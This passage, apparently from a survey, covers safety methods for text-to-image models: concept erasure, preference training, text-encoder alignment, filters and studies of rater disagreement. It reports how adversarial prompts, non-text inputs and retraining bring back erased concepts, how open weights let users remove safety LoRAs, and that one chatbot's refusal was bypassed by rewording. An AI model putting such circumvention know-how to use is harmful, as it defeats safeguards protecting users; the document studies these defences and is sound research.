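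Erasing a concept can also change the rest of the picture. ESD steers the model away from nudity without specifying what to draw instead, so the pose, the background or the person may change too. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) correct this with matched images. For nudity, they used an image editor to add clothes to unsafe images without changing the rest of the scene, and discarded pairs that no longer matched. Their method, PAIR, then uses ESD's formula with the safe image and its caption in place of the empty prompt.

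On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a vision-language classifier detected nudity in 2.7% of PAIR's images for I2P prompts, compared with 8.0% for ESD and 51.0% for the unedited model. The evidence that PAIR preserves the scene better is mixed. Its score for structural similarity to the original image was 75.1, barely above ESD's 74.6. Human judges who chose between PAIR and three other methods, including ESD, preferred PAIR's image 49% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But they judged removal and consistency together, so PAIR's stronger removal may account for part of its lead.

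### Incomplete removal

Some edits remove only a concept's most distinctive parts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church" with ESD-u, the edit removed the crosses from the model's pictures of churches but left the buildings. A classifier still recognised 54% of the pictures as churches, compared with 74% before the edit.

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes incomplete concept removal to a mismatch between training and use. An edited model denoises along a different path from the original, so it may reach half-finished images that its training never covered, and small errors can then build up from step to step.

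OPSD-Erase corrects this with on-policy training, in which the model learns from images it generates itself. The current version of the edited model generates an image from the unwanted prompt, and the software stores every intermediate state. At each state, a frozen copy of the original model computes the next step it would take for a safe prompt, and the edited model learns to take the same step. For harmless prompts, the process is the same except that the frozen copy also uses the original prompt, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

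The diagnosis fits some earlier methods better than others. UCE doesn't use half-finished images. Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD already takes its half-finished images from the model it is editing, and Zheng and colleagues left ESD out of the experiment that measured the mismatch. OPSD-Erase's advantage over ESD may therefore come as much from its safe prompts and its training on harmless ones as from fixing the mismatch.

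On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase reduced nudity from 34.7% to 0.5% on I2P prompts and from 58–83% to no more than 2% on four adversarial sets. FID stayed almost the same. An earlier method, TRCE, reached 1.3% on I2P and the same maximum of 2% on the adversarial sets.

The difference from ESD looks much larger, since Zheng and colleagues report that ESD reduced nudity only from 34.7% to 31.2%, about a tenth. Other papers also used NudeNet on I2P images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found far larger reductions with ESD: 64% in the UCE paper, 79% in Lee and colleagues' tests, 83% in the original ESD paper and 90% in Kim and colleagues' tests. The version of ESD, the selection of prompts and the detector's settings can all affect the result, so one paper's table is weak evidence of how well an older method works.

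Zheng and colleagues also tested Z-Image, a flow-matching model, which predicts a direction from noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise. OPSD-Erase reduced nudity on I2P from 10.6% to 1.1%. The researchers then tried to erase all seven I2P categories at once and compared the result with their own adaptation of ESD. GenEval, in the table, measures how accurately a model follows harmless prompts, and higher scores are better.

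| Z-Image version | Images flagged as unsafe | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 12.2% | 61.2 |
| Adapted ESD | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.2 |

The adapted ESD had the best safety score because it had ruined the model. A better adaptation might have done less damage, but methods that work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 won't necessarily work on newer models. Other researchers are developing erasure methods for flow-matching models. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains with rewards, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses on-policy training to erase several concepts.

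All these results come from written prompts, but people also start from existing pictures or teach a model a new subject from a few examples. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erased concepts reappear with other kinds of input, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten everyday concepts, such as "airplane" and "cat". Besides ESD and UCE, it tested Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased concept. The last two columns are for the non-text input that most often brought it back.

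| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Hardest non-text input | Same input with added defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 96.1% | 95.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 92.9% | 35.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 94.9% | 54.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 94.4% | 42.2% |

Receler's training protected it against adversarial prompts but not against the hardest non-text input. Weng and colleagues conclude that these concept-removal methods mainly break the link between words and images, while the model keeps most of its ability to draw the concept. They add a defence that puts noise into the part of the image where the concept is forming. It helps considerably, but it runs during generation and doesn't change the weights.

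The hardest condition assumes full access to the edited model, which users would have with a public release but not with a hosted service. These results contradict the 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. Zheng and colleagues make a narrower claim for OPSD-Erase. They tested only text prompts, don't guarantee that a concept will stay erased, and exclude attackers who retrain the model, because retraining can in principle restore what erasure removed.

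### One edit for every user

An edit to a model's weights affects everyone who uses those weights. If a company erases nudity to protect children, a medical illustrator using the same model also loses the ability to generate accurate anatomy. Rewording the prompt may not help, because methods such as ESD-u aim to remove nudity whether or not the prompt mentions it.

The usual tests of image quality don't measure this loss. Gandikota and colleagues describe the everyday captions they used for testing as free of nudity, and Zheng and colleagues removed prompts containing the erased concept before testing quality. So an erased model can get an excellent quality score even if it is useless to the illustrator.

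An operator could keep several versions of a model and give the illustrator a less restricted one. This becomes impractical as the choices multiply, because letting each user allow or ban ten categories would require up to 1,024 versions. Small add-ons take up less storage. PAIR, for example, trains only 0.05% as many parameters as the full model contains. But each add-on contains one fixed rule, and separate software has to decide which add-on each user gets. NLCE is more flexible because it selects the concepts to suppress for each prompt. An operator could in principle make that selection depend on the user, though Shi and colleagues did not test this.

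Erasure is more flexible when a policy only becomes stricter. Zheng and colleagues erased ten objects from Z-Image one after another, and all ten remained suppressed at the end, with little loss of quality. Their method has no step for restoring a concept, so an operator who later wants to allow one would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the other edits.

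## Training a model to prefer safe images, and how this compares with filtering

Erasing a concept requires naming it, but some harms depend on the whole scene. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knife, which is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. Preference training uses preference pairs instead of names. Each pair is two images for the same prompt, with one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better one.

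### Direct preference optimisation

An older way to learn from preferences is to train a reward model that scores outputs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as unstable and computationally intensive, since every update needs freshly generated samples, and the model can learn to produce outputs that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), first developed for language models in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly. Diffusion-DPO adapts this method to diffusion models.

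DPO uses the probability that the model produces each output. This is easy to calculate for a language model, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model reaches an image through dozens of noisy intermediate states, and countless sequences of states could end in the same image. Calculating the image's probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all those sequences.

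Diffusion-DPO substitutes the denoising error, which is the squared error the model was originally trained to reduce, for the image's probability. A small error suggests that the image is typical of what the model would generate for the prompt. With suitable weights, the average error over all noise levels also gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's probability.

In slightly shortened notation, Lei and colleagues give the loss for one pair as

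$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(-\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\Delta\bigr)$$

$$\Delta=\bigl[\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\bigr]-\bigl[\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\bigr]$$

Here $x^+$ is the preferred image and $x^-$ the rejected one. The model in training has squared error $\ell_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the same prompt and noise, has squared error $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. Some images are harder to denoise than others, so each bracket measures only how the error has changed since training began. $\Delta$ is negative if the model has improved on the preferred image relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to $\Delta$, $T$ is the number of timesteps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that can depend on the signal-to-noise ratio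 at timestep $t$.

Suppose the prompt is "a soldier after the battle", the preferred image shows a soldier resting, and the rejected one shows a mutilated body. Suppose also that the factors in front of $\Delta$ multiply to 20.

| | Error on safe image | Error on violent image | $\Delta$ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended change | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
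| Opposite change | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Both errors rise | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

In the second row, $\Delta$ is (0.38 − 0.40) − (0.33 − 0.30) = −0.05. Training lowers the loss by pushing the error on the safe image down and the error on the violent image up. This push is about half as strong in the second row as at the start, which keeps training from endlessly pushing apart a pair it has already separated. The violent image still has the smaller error in that row, though. The loss measures change from the original model, so a low loss doesn't prove that the safe image has become more likely than the violent one.

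The last row has the lowest loss, even though the model has become worse at both images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that ordinary Diffusion-DPO can produce this result. They scale down the part of each update that comes from the rejected image just enough to keep the error on the preferred image from rising.

### SafetyDPO

Liu and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to safety in December 2024. They called their method SafetyDPO, then renamed it AlignGuard in a June 2025 revision of the paper.

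They started from 723 harmful concepts, such as "homicide", in the same seven categories as I2P. A language model wrote captions describing a harmful scene for each concept, then rewrote each caption to remove the harm. The image model they intended to train generated an image from each caption, harmful and safe. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which they used 15,690 for training and the rest for testing.

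The software always marked the safe picture in each pair as preferred, without a person comparing the two. Whoever wrote the list of concepts decided what counts as harmful, and the labelling rule applied that decision to every future user. If a pair contained an anatomical nude and a clothed figure, the rule would favour the clothed figure for a medical illustrator and a child alike. Lei and colleagues later changed this step by reversing the preference for simulated users who allow the concept.

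The safe pictures differ from the harmful ones in more than safety. According to the supplement to *AlignGuard* (2025), the instruction for rewriting captions asked for a "very positive statement", which could be the opposite of the original. Training may therefore teach the model to make pictures more cheerful as well as safer. In a study, 23 volunteers rated SafetyDPO's pictures slightly higher than the original model's for how well they followed harmless prompts. The researchers attribute this to the visually pleasing effects of the safe training images.

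Training uses each pair twice, once with the harmful caption as the prompt and once with the safe caption, and favors the safe picture both times. With the harmful caption, the model learns to ignore part of the request. Training on the safe caption helps it keep following ordinary prompts. When Liu and colleagues left out the safe-caption training, inappropriate probability (IP) on the test prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.16, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 32.3 to 30.8.

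A single LoRA (a set of extra weights) did not work well for all 723 concepts, so the researchers trained a separate one for each of the seven categories and combined them with a procedure called Co-Merge. Co-Merge runs 100 harmful prompts through every LoRA and records which one responds most strongly at each position in the network. At each position, the merged LoRA copies the weights of the LoRA that responded most strongly to the most prompts. IP ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 across the categories with the merged LoRA, compared with 0.16 to 0.22 with a single LoRA trained on everything.

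The next table compares SafetyDPO with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give IP on the researchers' own test prompts and on the I2P and Unsafe Diffusion prompt sets.

| Method | Own test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 33.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 32.2 |
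| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 32.0 |
| SafetyDPO | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 32.3 |

The detectors' false alarms alone could account for SafetyDPO's IP of 0.11 on I2P. IP also fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on prompts about 200 concepts that were not in the training data. But in the comparison, the three earlier methods were given only the names of the seven categories, while SafetyDPO learned from thousands of images. When the researchers gave UCE all 723 concepts, its IP on the first set fell to 0.02 and its CLIP score fell to 3.1, because the edit had broken the model.

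SafetyDPO did less well in an outside test by Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one set of ordinary sexual prompts and four adversarial sets, and on average 36.5% of the prompts still produced nudity. In Liu and colleagues' own adversarial tests, on version 1.5, IP never exceeded 0.12. The models and detectors differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the original results don't transfer well.

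Later work has mostly changed the training objective. *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for unsafe outputs, so that training can favour images people like while keeping the penalty low. In *DETONATE*, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues introduce a benchmark and a variant of DPO based on kernels, functions that measure similarity. Researchers have also returned to reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO generates images with the current model, scores them and adjusts the weights to make better images more likely. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys its many extensions, for goals such as legible text and photorealism. The same approach can train for safety if a harm detector does the scoring, but the detector's definition of harm then determines what the model learns to avoid.

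### Aligning the text encoder

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, left the denoising network alone and retrained only the text encoder. They needed no images or preference pairs, only 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts and generated pictures. Training minimises

$$L_u-\lambda L_e$$

The first term, $L_u$, is the average distance between the old and new vectors of safe prompts. The second, $L_e$, measures how far the vectors of unsafe prompts have turned from their old directions, and is largest when old and new are at right angles. The setting $\lambda$, normally 0.2, balances the two. The denoising network then receives an almost unchanged vector for "sheep on a road", but a vector pointing in a new direction for "nude woman". The loss does not specify what the model should draw in place of the nude.

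On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed at least 98.7% of exposed body parts on four sets of manually written prompts and at least 98.4% on three adversarial sets. To measure side effects, Hu and colleagues generated images from the same safe prompts and the same starting noise before and after training. They compared each pair with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. SafeText scored 0.21 to 0.22, and six other methods scored 0.50 to 0.67.

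SafeText's uniform policy comes from the labels on its training prompts. Hu and colleagues used prompts from Civitai, which were rated from 0 to 32 for unsafe content. They drew their safe prompts from those rated 1 or below and their unsafe prompts from those rated above 8. Training therefore excluded the prompts in between, which probably include many artistic nudes and mild horror scenes. The good LPIPS scores are little evidence of how SafeText handles such prompts.

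Safeguards can make images for everyday prompts less accurate even when the usual scores barely change. Yousaf and colleagues tested several safeguards with TIFA, a benchmark of 25,829 questions about images generated from 4,081 prompts, such as how many objects there are or what colour they are. One text-encoder method, DES, stopped nearly all the attacks. Its CLIP score was only one point below the original model's, and its FID was slightly better. But the share of questions answered correctly fell from 76.3% with the original model to 71.6% with DES, and from 84.1% to 71.1% for questions about food. With another method, AdvUnlearn, the overall share was 63.1%.

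The researchers found that training had pushed the vectors of harmless prompts closer together and changed which ones were neighbours. If "two red vases" and "three red vases" get nearly the same vector, the denoising network has little information to distinguish them. DES keeps each harmless prompt near its old vector, but it checks each prompt separately, so small independent shifts can still change the distances between prompts. SafeText's first term has the same weakness in principle, although Yousaf and colleagues did not test SafeText. Their method, SAGE, adds penalties to DES for reducing the vectors' overall spread and for changing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. With SAGE, 75.4% of the questions were answered correctly, and nudity appeared for 1.2% of harmful prompts, down from 67.6%.

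### Filters and trained models on the same prompts

Few studies test both kinds of control on the same prompts. Yousaf and colleagues did so with four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows some of the average failure rates they reported.

| Safeguard | Type | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | Guidance | 61.6% |
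| SAFREE | Guidance | 44.3% |
| Microsoft's filter | Filter | 40.2% |
| OpenAI's filter | Filter | 30.3% |
| Latent Guard | Filter | 27.9% |
| ESD | Erasure | 15.4% |
| GuardT2I | Filter | 5.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text-encoder training | 1.4% |
| SAGE | Text-encoder training | 0.9% |

The best trained models beat every filter, but the two groups were scored differently. A filter failed if the prompt got past it, while the other methods failed only if NudeNet found nudity in the picture. Some prompts that got past a filter would have produced harmless pictures, so the table somewhat overstates the filters' failures.

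Filters did better in a broader test with plainly worded prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* in 14 categories, including drugs, logos and political figures. They generated two images per prompt and counted a failure if either showed the intended harm. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 79.0% of the prompts. A simple word list cut this to 11.9% and a text classifier to 17.0%, while two image classifiers cut it only to 51.0% and 66.2%. For cartoon characters under copyright, the word list reduced failures from 82.6% to 3.0%. From the same baseline, the best in-model method, TRCE, reduced failures to 15.7%, and UCE reduced them to 54.5%. Suppressing all characters inside the model is hard because they look so different from one another, but most have names that can be put on a word list.

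The word list had a big advantage because Zhang and colleagues compiled it for the benchmark's own categories and had a language model polish the prompts until the risk was clear. Adversarial prompts with invented words often got past it. More seriously, neither study reports how many harmless prompts the filters blocked. A filter that refused everything would have scored best on both tests. We therefore can't tell from these results whether filters or trained models strike the better balance between allowing harmful images and refusing harmless prompts.

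### Effects on harmless prompts

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) help explain why both approaches have trouble with the same requests. They trained a simple classifier to separate the text vectors of harmful terms from those of ordinary harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of new harmful terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms, but it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from nearby topics, such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports. They then removed the directions associated with harm from all the vectors, much as SAFREE does. The terms from nearby topics lost more of their meaning than ordinary terms did, and removing more directions increased the damage.

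A filter might therefore block a first-aid trainer's request for a picture of a bleeding wound, while an altered model might return a picture without the wound. A filter doesn't change the pictures it allows, so it affects only the users it blocks, whereas training changes the model for everyone, usually by a little. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, SafetyDPO lowered the share of correct TIFA answers from 79.1% to 75.9%.

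When a filter blocks a request, the trainer can at least see that it has been blocked, and can rephrase it or complain. SafetyDPO's silent substitution was a deliberate choice. Liu and colleagues also tried training the model to answer harmful prompts with a black image or with a warning sign over the harmful picture. IP was 0.21 with black images and 0.16 with warning signs, compared with 0.07 for ordinary safe pictures. Black images also made the model worse at everyday captions. Warning signs did not, and their IP may be overstated because the detectors could react to whatever remained visible behind the sign. It may therefore be feasible to train a model that refuses openly.

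### Changing, checking and running the controls

An operator can add or remove a blocklist word in minutes. To add a category to SafetyDPO, the operator has to generate new pairs, train another LoRA, merge again and retest the whole model for side effects. On one graphics processor, training takes about two hours per category for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

Removing a rule is harder still, because the effects of SafetyDPO's separate LoRAs overlap too much for an operator to allow a category by leaving out its LoRA. The LoRA trained on hate reduced IP for sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11, more than the LoRA trained on sexual content did. Leaving out the sexual-content LoRA would probably not restore accurate anatomy for the medical illustrator.

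Filters are also easier to audit. An auditor can run labelled prompts or images through a filter, count how often it blocks safe content or lets unsafe content through, and see which rule or score caused each block. To audit a trained model, the auditor has to generate images and have people or another classifier judge them, so the classifier's mistakes affect the result. The auditor also has to check whether the training made images for unrelated prompts worse. But outsiders often can't inspect a company's filters, while they can examine a published model closely.

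A model trained for safety costs less to run than one with a filter. Once the developer has merged SafetyDPO's weights into the model, generating an image takes no longer than before. A filter adds computation to every request. A prompt filter also saves computation by blocking some requests before the model generates an image, but an image filter can act only afterwards.

### When the weights are public

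When a developer publishes a model, anyone who runs it can leave out the filters, so the main protection becomes the alignment built into the model itself. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 40.6 million images on Civitai that found the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of the flagged content may be lawful adult material, but the study shows that people widely use open models to make images that many hosted services would block.

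The supplement to *AlignGuard* advises developers to merge the safety LoRA into the weights and publish only the merged model. If they publish the original model and the LoRA separately, a user can simply leave the LoRA out. The advice works only if the original stays private, and the Stable Diffusion models in these experiments were already public. Users can also undo methods that change only the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a public CLIP encoder and they can put the original back. Even when the LoRA is merged, users can retrain the model to undo the safety training.

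### Using both

For a hosted model, the *AlignGuard* supplement recommends adding a separate safeguard such as Latent Guard. If training makes a model less likely to draw harmful images, the filter has fewer to catch. In the earlier example of a million requests, a filter that caught 95% of the 10,000 harmful ones missed 500. If training prevented harm in 80% of those 10,000, a filter that caught only 75% of the remaining 2,000 would also miss 500. The operator could therefore set a more lenient threshold and block fewer harmless requests.

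That calculation assumes that the remaining harmful images are no harder to catch than the rest, which may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues also ran their word list, text classifier and two image classifiers together. If the four had made unrelated mistakes, only about 1.4% of prompts would still have produced harmful images, based on their average results. The actual figure was 8.9%, because prompts that got past one filter tended to get past the others. A trained model and a filter could also miss the same harmful requests, especially if both depend on CLIP's text vectors. A classifier that examines the finished picture is more likely to catch what a retrained text encoder misses.

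## How far people disagree about which images are harmful

How well a uniform policy serves its users depends on how much they disagree about which images are harmful.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *Whose View of Safety?* by asking 637 people to rate generated images. They published the ratings as the DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) dataset.

### The DIVE study

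The researchers wanted to study broad groups as well as groups that combine several traits, such as young Black women. They divided the raters into 30 groups of similar size, using two genders, three age bands (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and five ethnic groups (Black, East Asian, Latinx, South Asian and White). All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content.

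The 1,000 images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Prompts included "beautiful secretary", "police brutality" and "a group of typical scientists". Each person saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them, and each image received about 32 ratings.

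Raters judged how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They answered each question on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), and could also answer "unsure".

Agreement between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When the researchers took the higher of each rater's two scores, only about 15 of the 32 raters typically gave an image its most common score.

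Groups differed much less than this might suggest. The next table shows the average scores for harm to oneself and the probability that someone from the first group gives a higher score than someone from the second. A probability of 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Average scores, harm to oneself | Probability, harm to oneself | Probability, harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
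| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

If we repeatedly picked a woman and a man of the same age band and ethnicity and compared their ratings of images on the same topic, the woman's rating would be higher about 55 times in 100, with ties split evenly. Between a Black and a White rater, the Black rater's would be higher 57 times in 100. These differences are statistically significant, but a person's gender or ethnicity is a poor guide to what they will think of an image.

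The groups differed less about harm to others than about their own reactions to the images. A company needs the judgments about others to write one policy for everybody, but personal reactions matter more for a user-specific policy.

### How cohesive the groups are

Average scores can hide disagreement within a group. Rastogi and colleagues therefore used the group association index (GAI), which compares a group's agreement among its own members with its agreement with everyone else:

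$$\mathrm{GAI}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and other raters}}$$

A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Here are the results for some of the groups:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
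| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| Black raters aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 or over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Grouping raters by more than one trait sometimes revealed agreement that did not appear in the broader groups. Age alone made almost no difference, for example, but young Black raters agreed with one another more than any other group in the table did. Only the three results for Black raters remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

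The index is a ratio, so a high value doesn't mean that a group agrees strongly. Young Black raters, for example, still disagreed a great deal, with agreement of only 0.33 among themselves. Older East Asian raters agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so it would make little sense to treat them as a group with its own standard.

### Group averages and individuals

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DIVE with a model that separates the effects of raters and images:

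$$H_{ij}=\beta_0+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the score that rater $i$ gives image $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the average. The term $u_i$ is higher for stricter raters, $v_j$ is higher for images that people generally find more harmful, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model reduced the variation in $u_i$ by only 8.9%, so these traits explain little of why some raters are stricter than others. This version of the model measures only general strictness, so it could miss a group that objects strongly to one kind of image but is lenient about the rest.

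*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for text. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 written requests. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model included interactions between traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The requests ranged from harmless to extreme, which limited how much of the variation traits could explain.

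### How the choice of images and raters affects the result

The agreement score of 0.24 almost certainly exaggerates how much people disagree about images in general, because DIVE leaves out many clear cases. Five policy raters trained in safety guidelines had already judged each of the contest's images, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that had split the raters. All five agreed on roughly 78% of the contest's images but only 42% of those in DIVE, and the share that all five considered unsafe fell from 44% to less than 6%. DIVE can't show how often people would disagree about the pictures that ordinary users request.

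The choice of raters may have had the opposite effect. All of them were willing to look at harmful content, lived in one of two English-speaking countries, and had at least a technical or community college education.

Saakyan and colleagues used the raters' 50 countries of birth to look for cultural differences. They placed the countries on a map divided into four quadrants by two axes from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression.

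Among the 887 images with enough ratings, they then found 123 (13.9%) that most people in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. For 85 of these, it was the quadrant with traditional and survival values. If a company recruited no raters from that quadrant, its tests would probably mark those 85 images as safe.

That estimate depends heavily on definitions. Saakyan and colleagues counted any score above 0 as "unsafe" and accepted as few as three ratings from a quadrant. When they required a 70% rather than a 50% probability that only one quadrant objected, the share fell to 5.6%. Adding cultural background to a model that already included age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions for six of the eight datasets they examined, but not for DIVE.

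### Comparison with policy raters and classifiers

Companies usually rely on trained raters or classifiers to check images, so Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with both. The majority vote of the five policy raters marked 24% of the images as unsafe, while the classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 marked 34% and 25%. The table shows how often all three gave the same result.

| Type of image | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
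| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 307 of 450 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 115 of 300 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 87 of 250 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

The researchers then treated DIVE's most common score for each image as the correct answer. By that standard, the policy raters and both classifiers missed a large share of the harmful images about bias. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones.

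Bias is hard to detect because it often depends on what a picture implies. If the prompt "a group of typical scientists" produces only White men, a viewer has to compare the picture with the prompt and notice who is missing, because no single object in the picture is harmful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both ShieldGemma and the policy raters. ShieldGemma has no policy on bias, so it was bound to miss such images. The researchers' choice of images put the policy raters at a disadvantage. For 37% of the images in DIVE, the person who submitted the image to the contest considered it unsafe and all five policy raters considered it safe. The reference score also used the higher of each person's two answers, which makes more images count as harmful. The contrast between bias and explicit content is therefore more informative than the miss rates.

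Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the images that only the group's panel tended to flag. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the count was 24 to 28 of the 450 images about bias. Women's panels flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men's panels passed. A company that uses five raters per image could therefore reach a different verdict on about one in twenty of these disputed images by recruiting different people.

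A diverse group of raters can be more lenient than experts. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which reports earlier work on the same subject, describes violent images that experts considered unsafe but a diverse group of raters considered safe.

### Predicting ratings with a language model

Human ratings are expensive. Rating DIVE's 1,000 images cost about $14,000, at $22.50 for each of the 637 raters. If a language model could predict how different people would rate an image, a company could check far more images and adapt its policy without asking everyone.

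Rastogi and colleagues tested this with a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that accepts images. They gave it the task, the image and a description of the rater, such as an Asian woman aged 44 or over. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the model's scores matched the raters' scores. Tau is 1 if both sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

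The average was 0.23. If there were no ties, this would mean the model and a human rater agreed on which of two images was more harmful about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding examples of human ratings to the instructions didn't help.

Without a description of the rater, the correlation was only 0.024; with one, it was nearly ten times higher. Some or all of that improvement may come from a clearer explanation of the scale rather than from the demographics. The model was told that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe only when it was also given the demographics. Otherwise, it was told to give a score from 0 to 4 but not which end was harmful.

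Saakyan and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and two fine-tuned open models to predict the verdicts of the four cultural quadrants. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". All of the models were fairly small, and a larger one might do better.

A person's own ratings seem more useful than a demographic label for predicting which images they will find harmful. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to personal judgements improved predictions with every method they tried, though much error remained. This supports asking people about their preferences rather than guessing from their group, which also risks stereotyping them.

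### Hijabs and dresses

Someone's view of harm can become part of a product without anyone describing it as a cultural choice. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, reports that the Guardian's US operation asked four chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed it, but both refused to remove a dress from another AI-generated picture.

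When asked about the difference between removing a dress and removing a hijab, ChatGPT replied that "removing a dress would expose the person's body", whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Both answers treat nudity as the boundary. That fits what people who show their hair in public expect, but a woman who covers her hair may see both edits as exposing something she has chosen to keep private. ChatGPT later accepted that exposing her hair could violate her privacy or religious practice.

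Common safety tools use the same boundary. None of NudeNet's 18 labels covers hair, so a benchmark that relies on NudeNet would count the edited picture as safe.

ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit, so its behaviour looks more like a general rule that religious dress is ordinary clothing than a special rule about Muslims. Such a rule affects people who wear religious dress much more than people who don't.

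Google's Gemini was less consistent. It refused to remove the hijab, citing the lack of consent, but produced an image of the woman without it when the tester asked for a more "western" appearance. The safeguard seems to have caught one wording and missed the other, which is an error in applying a rule. Anthropic's Claude can't edit images and responded that it would refuse such a request anyway.

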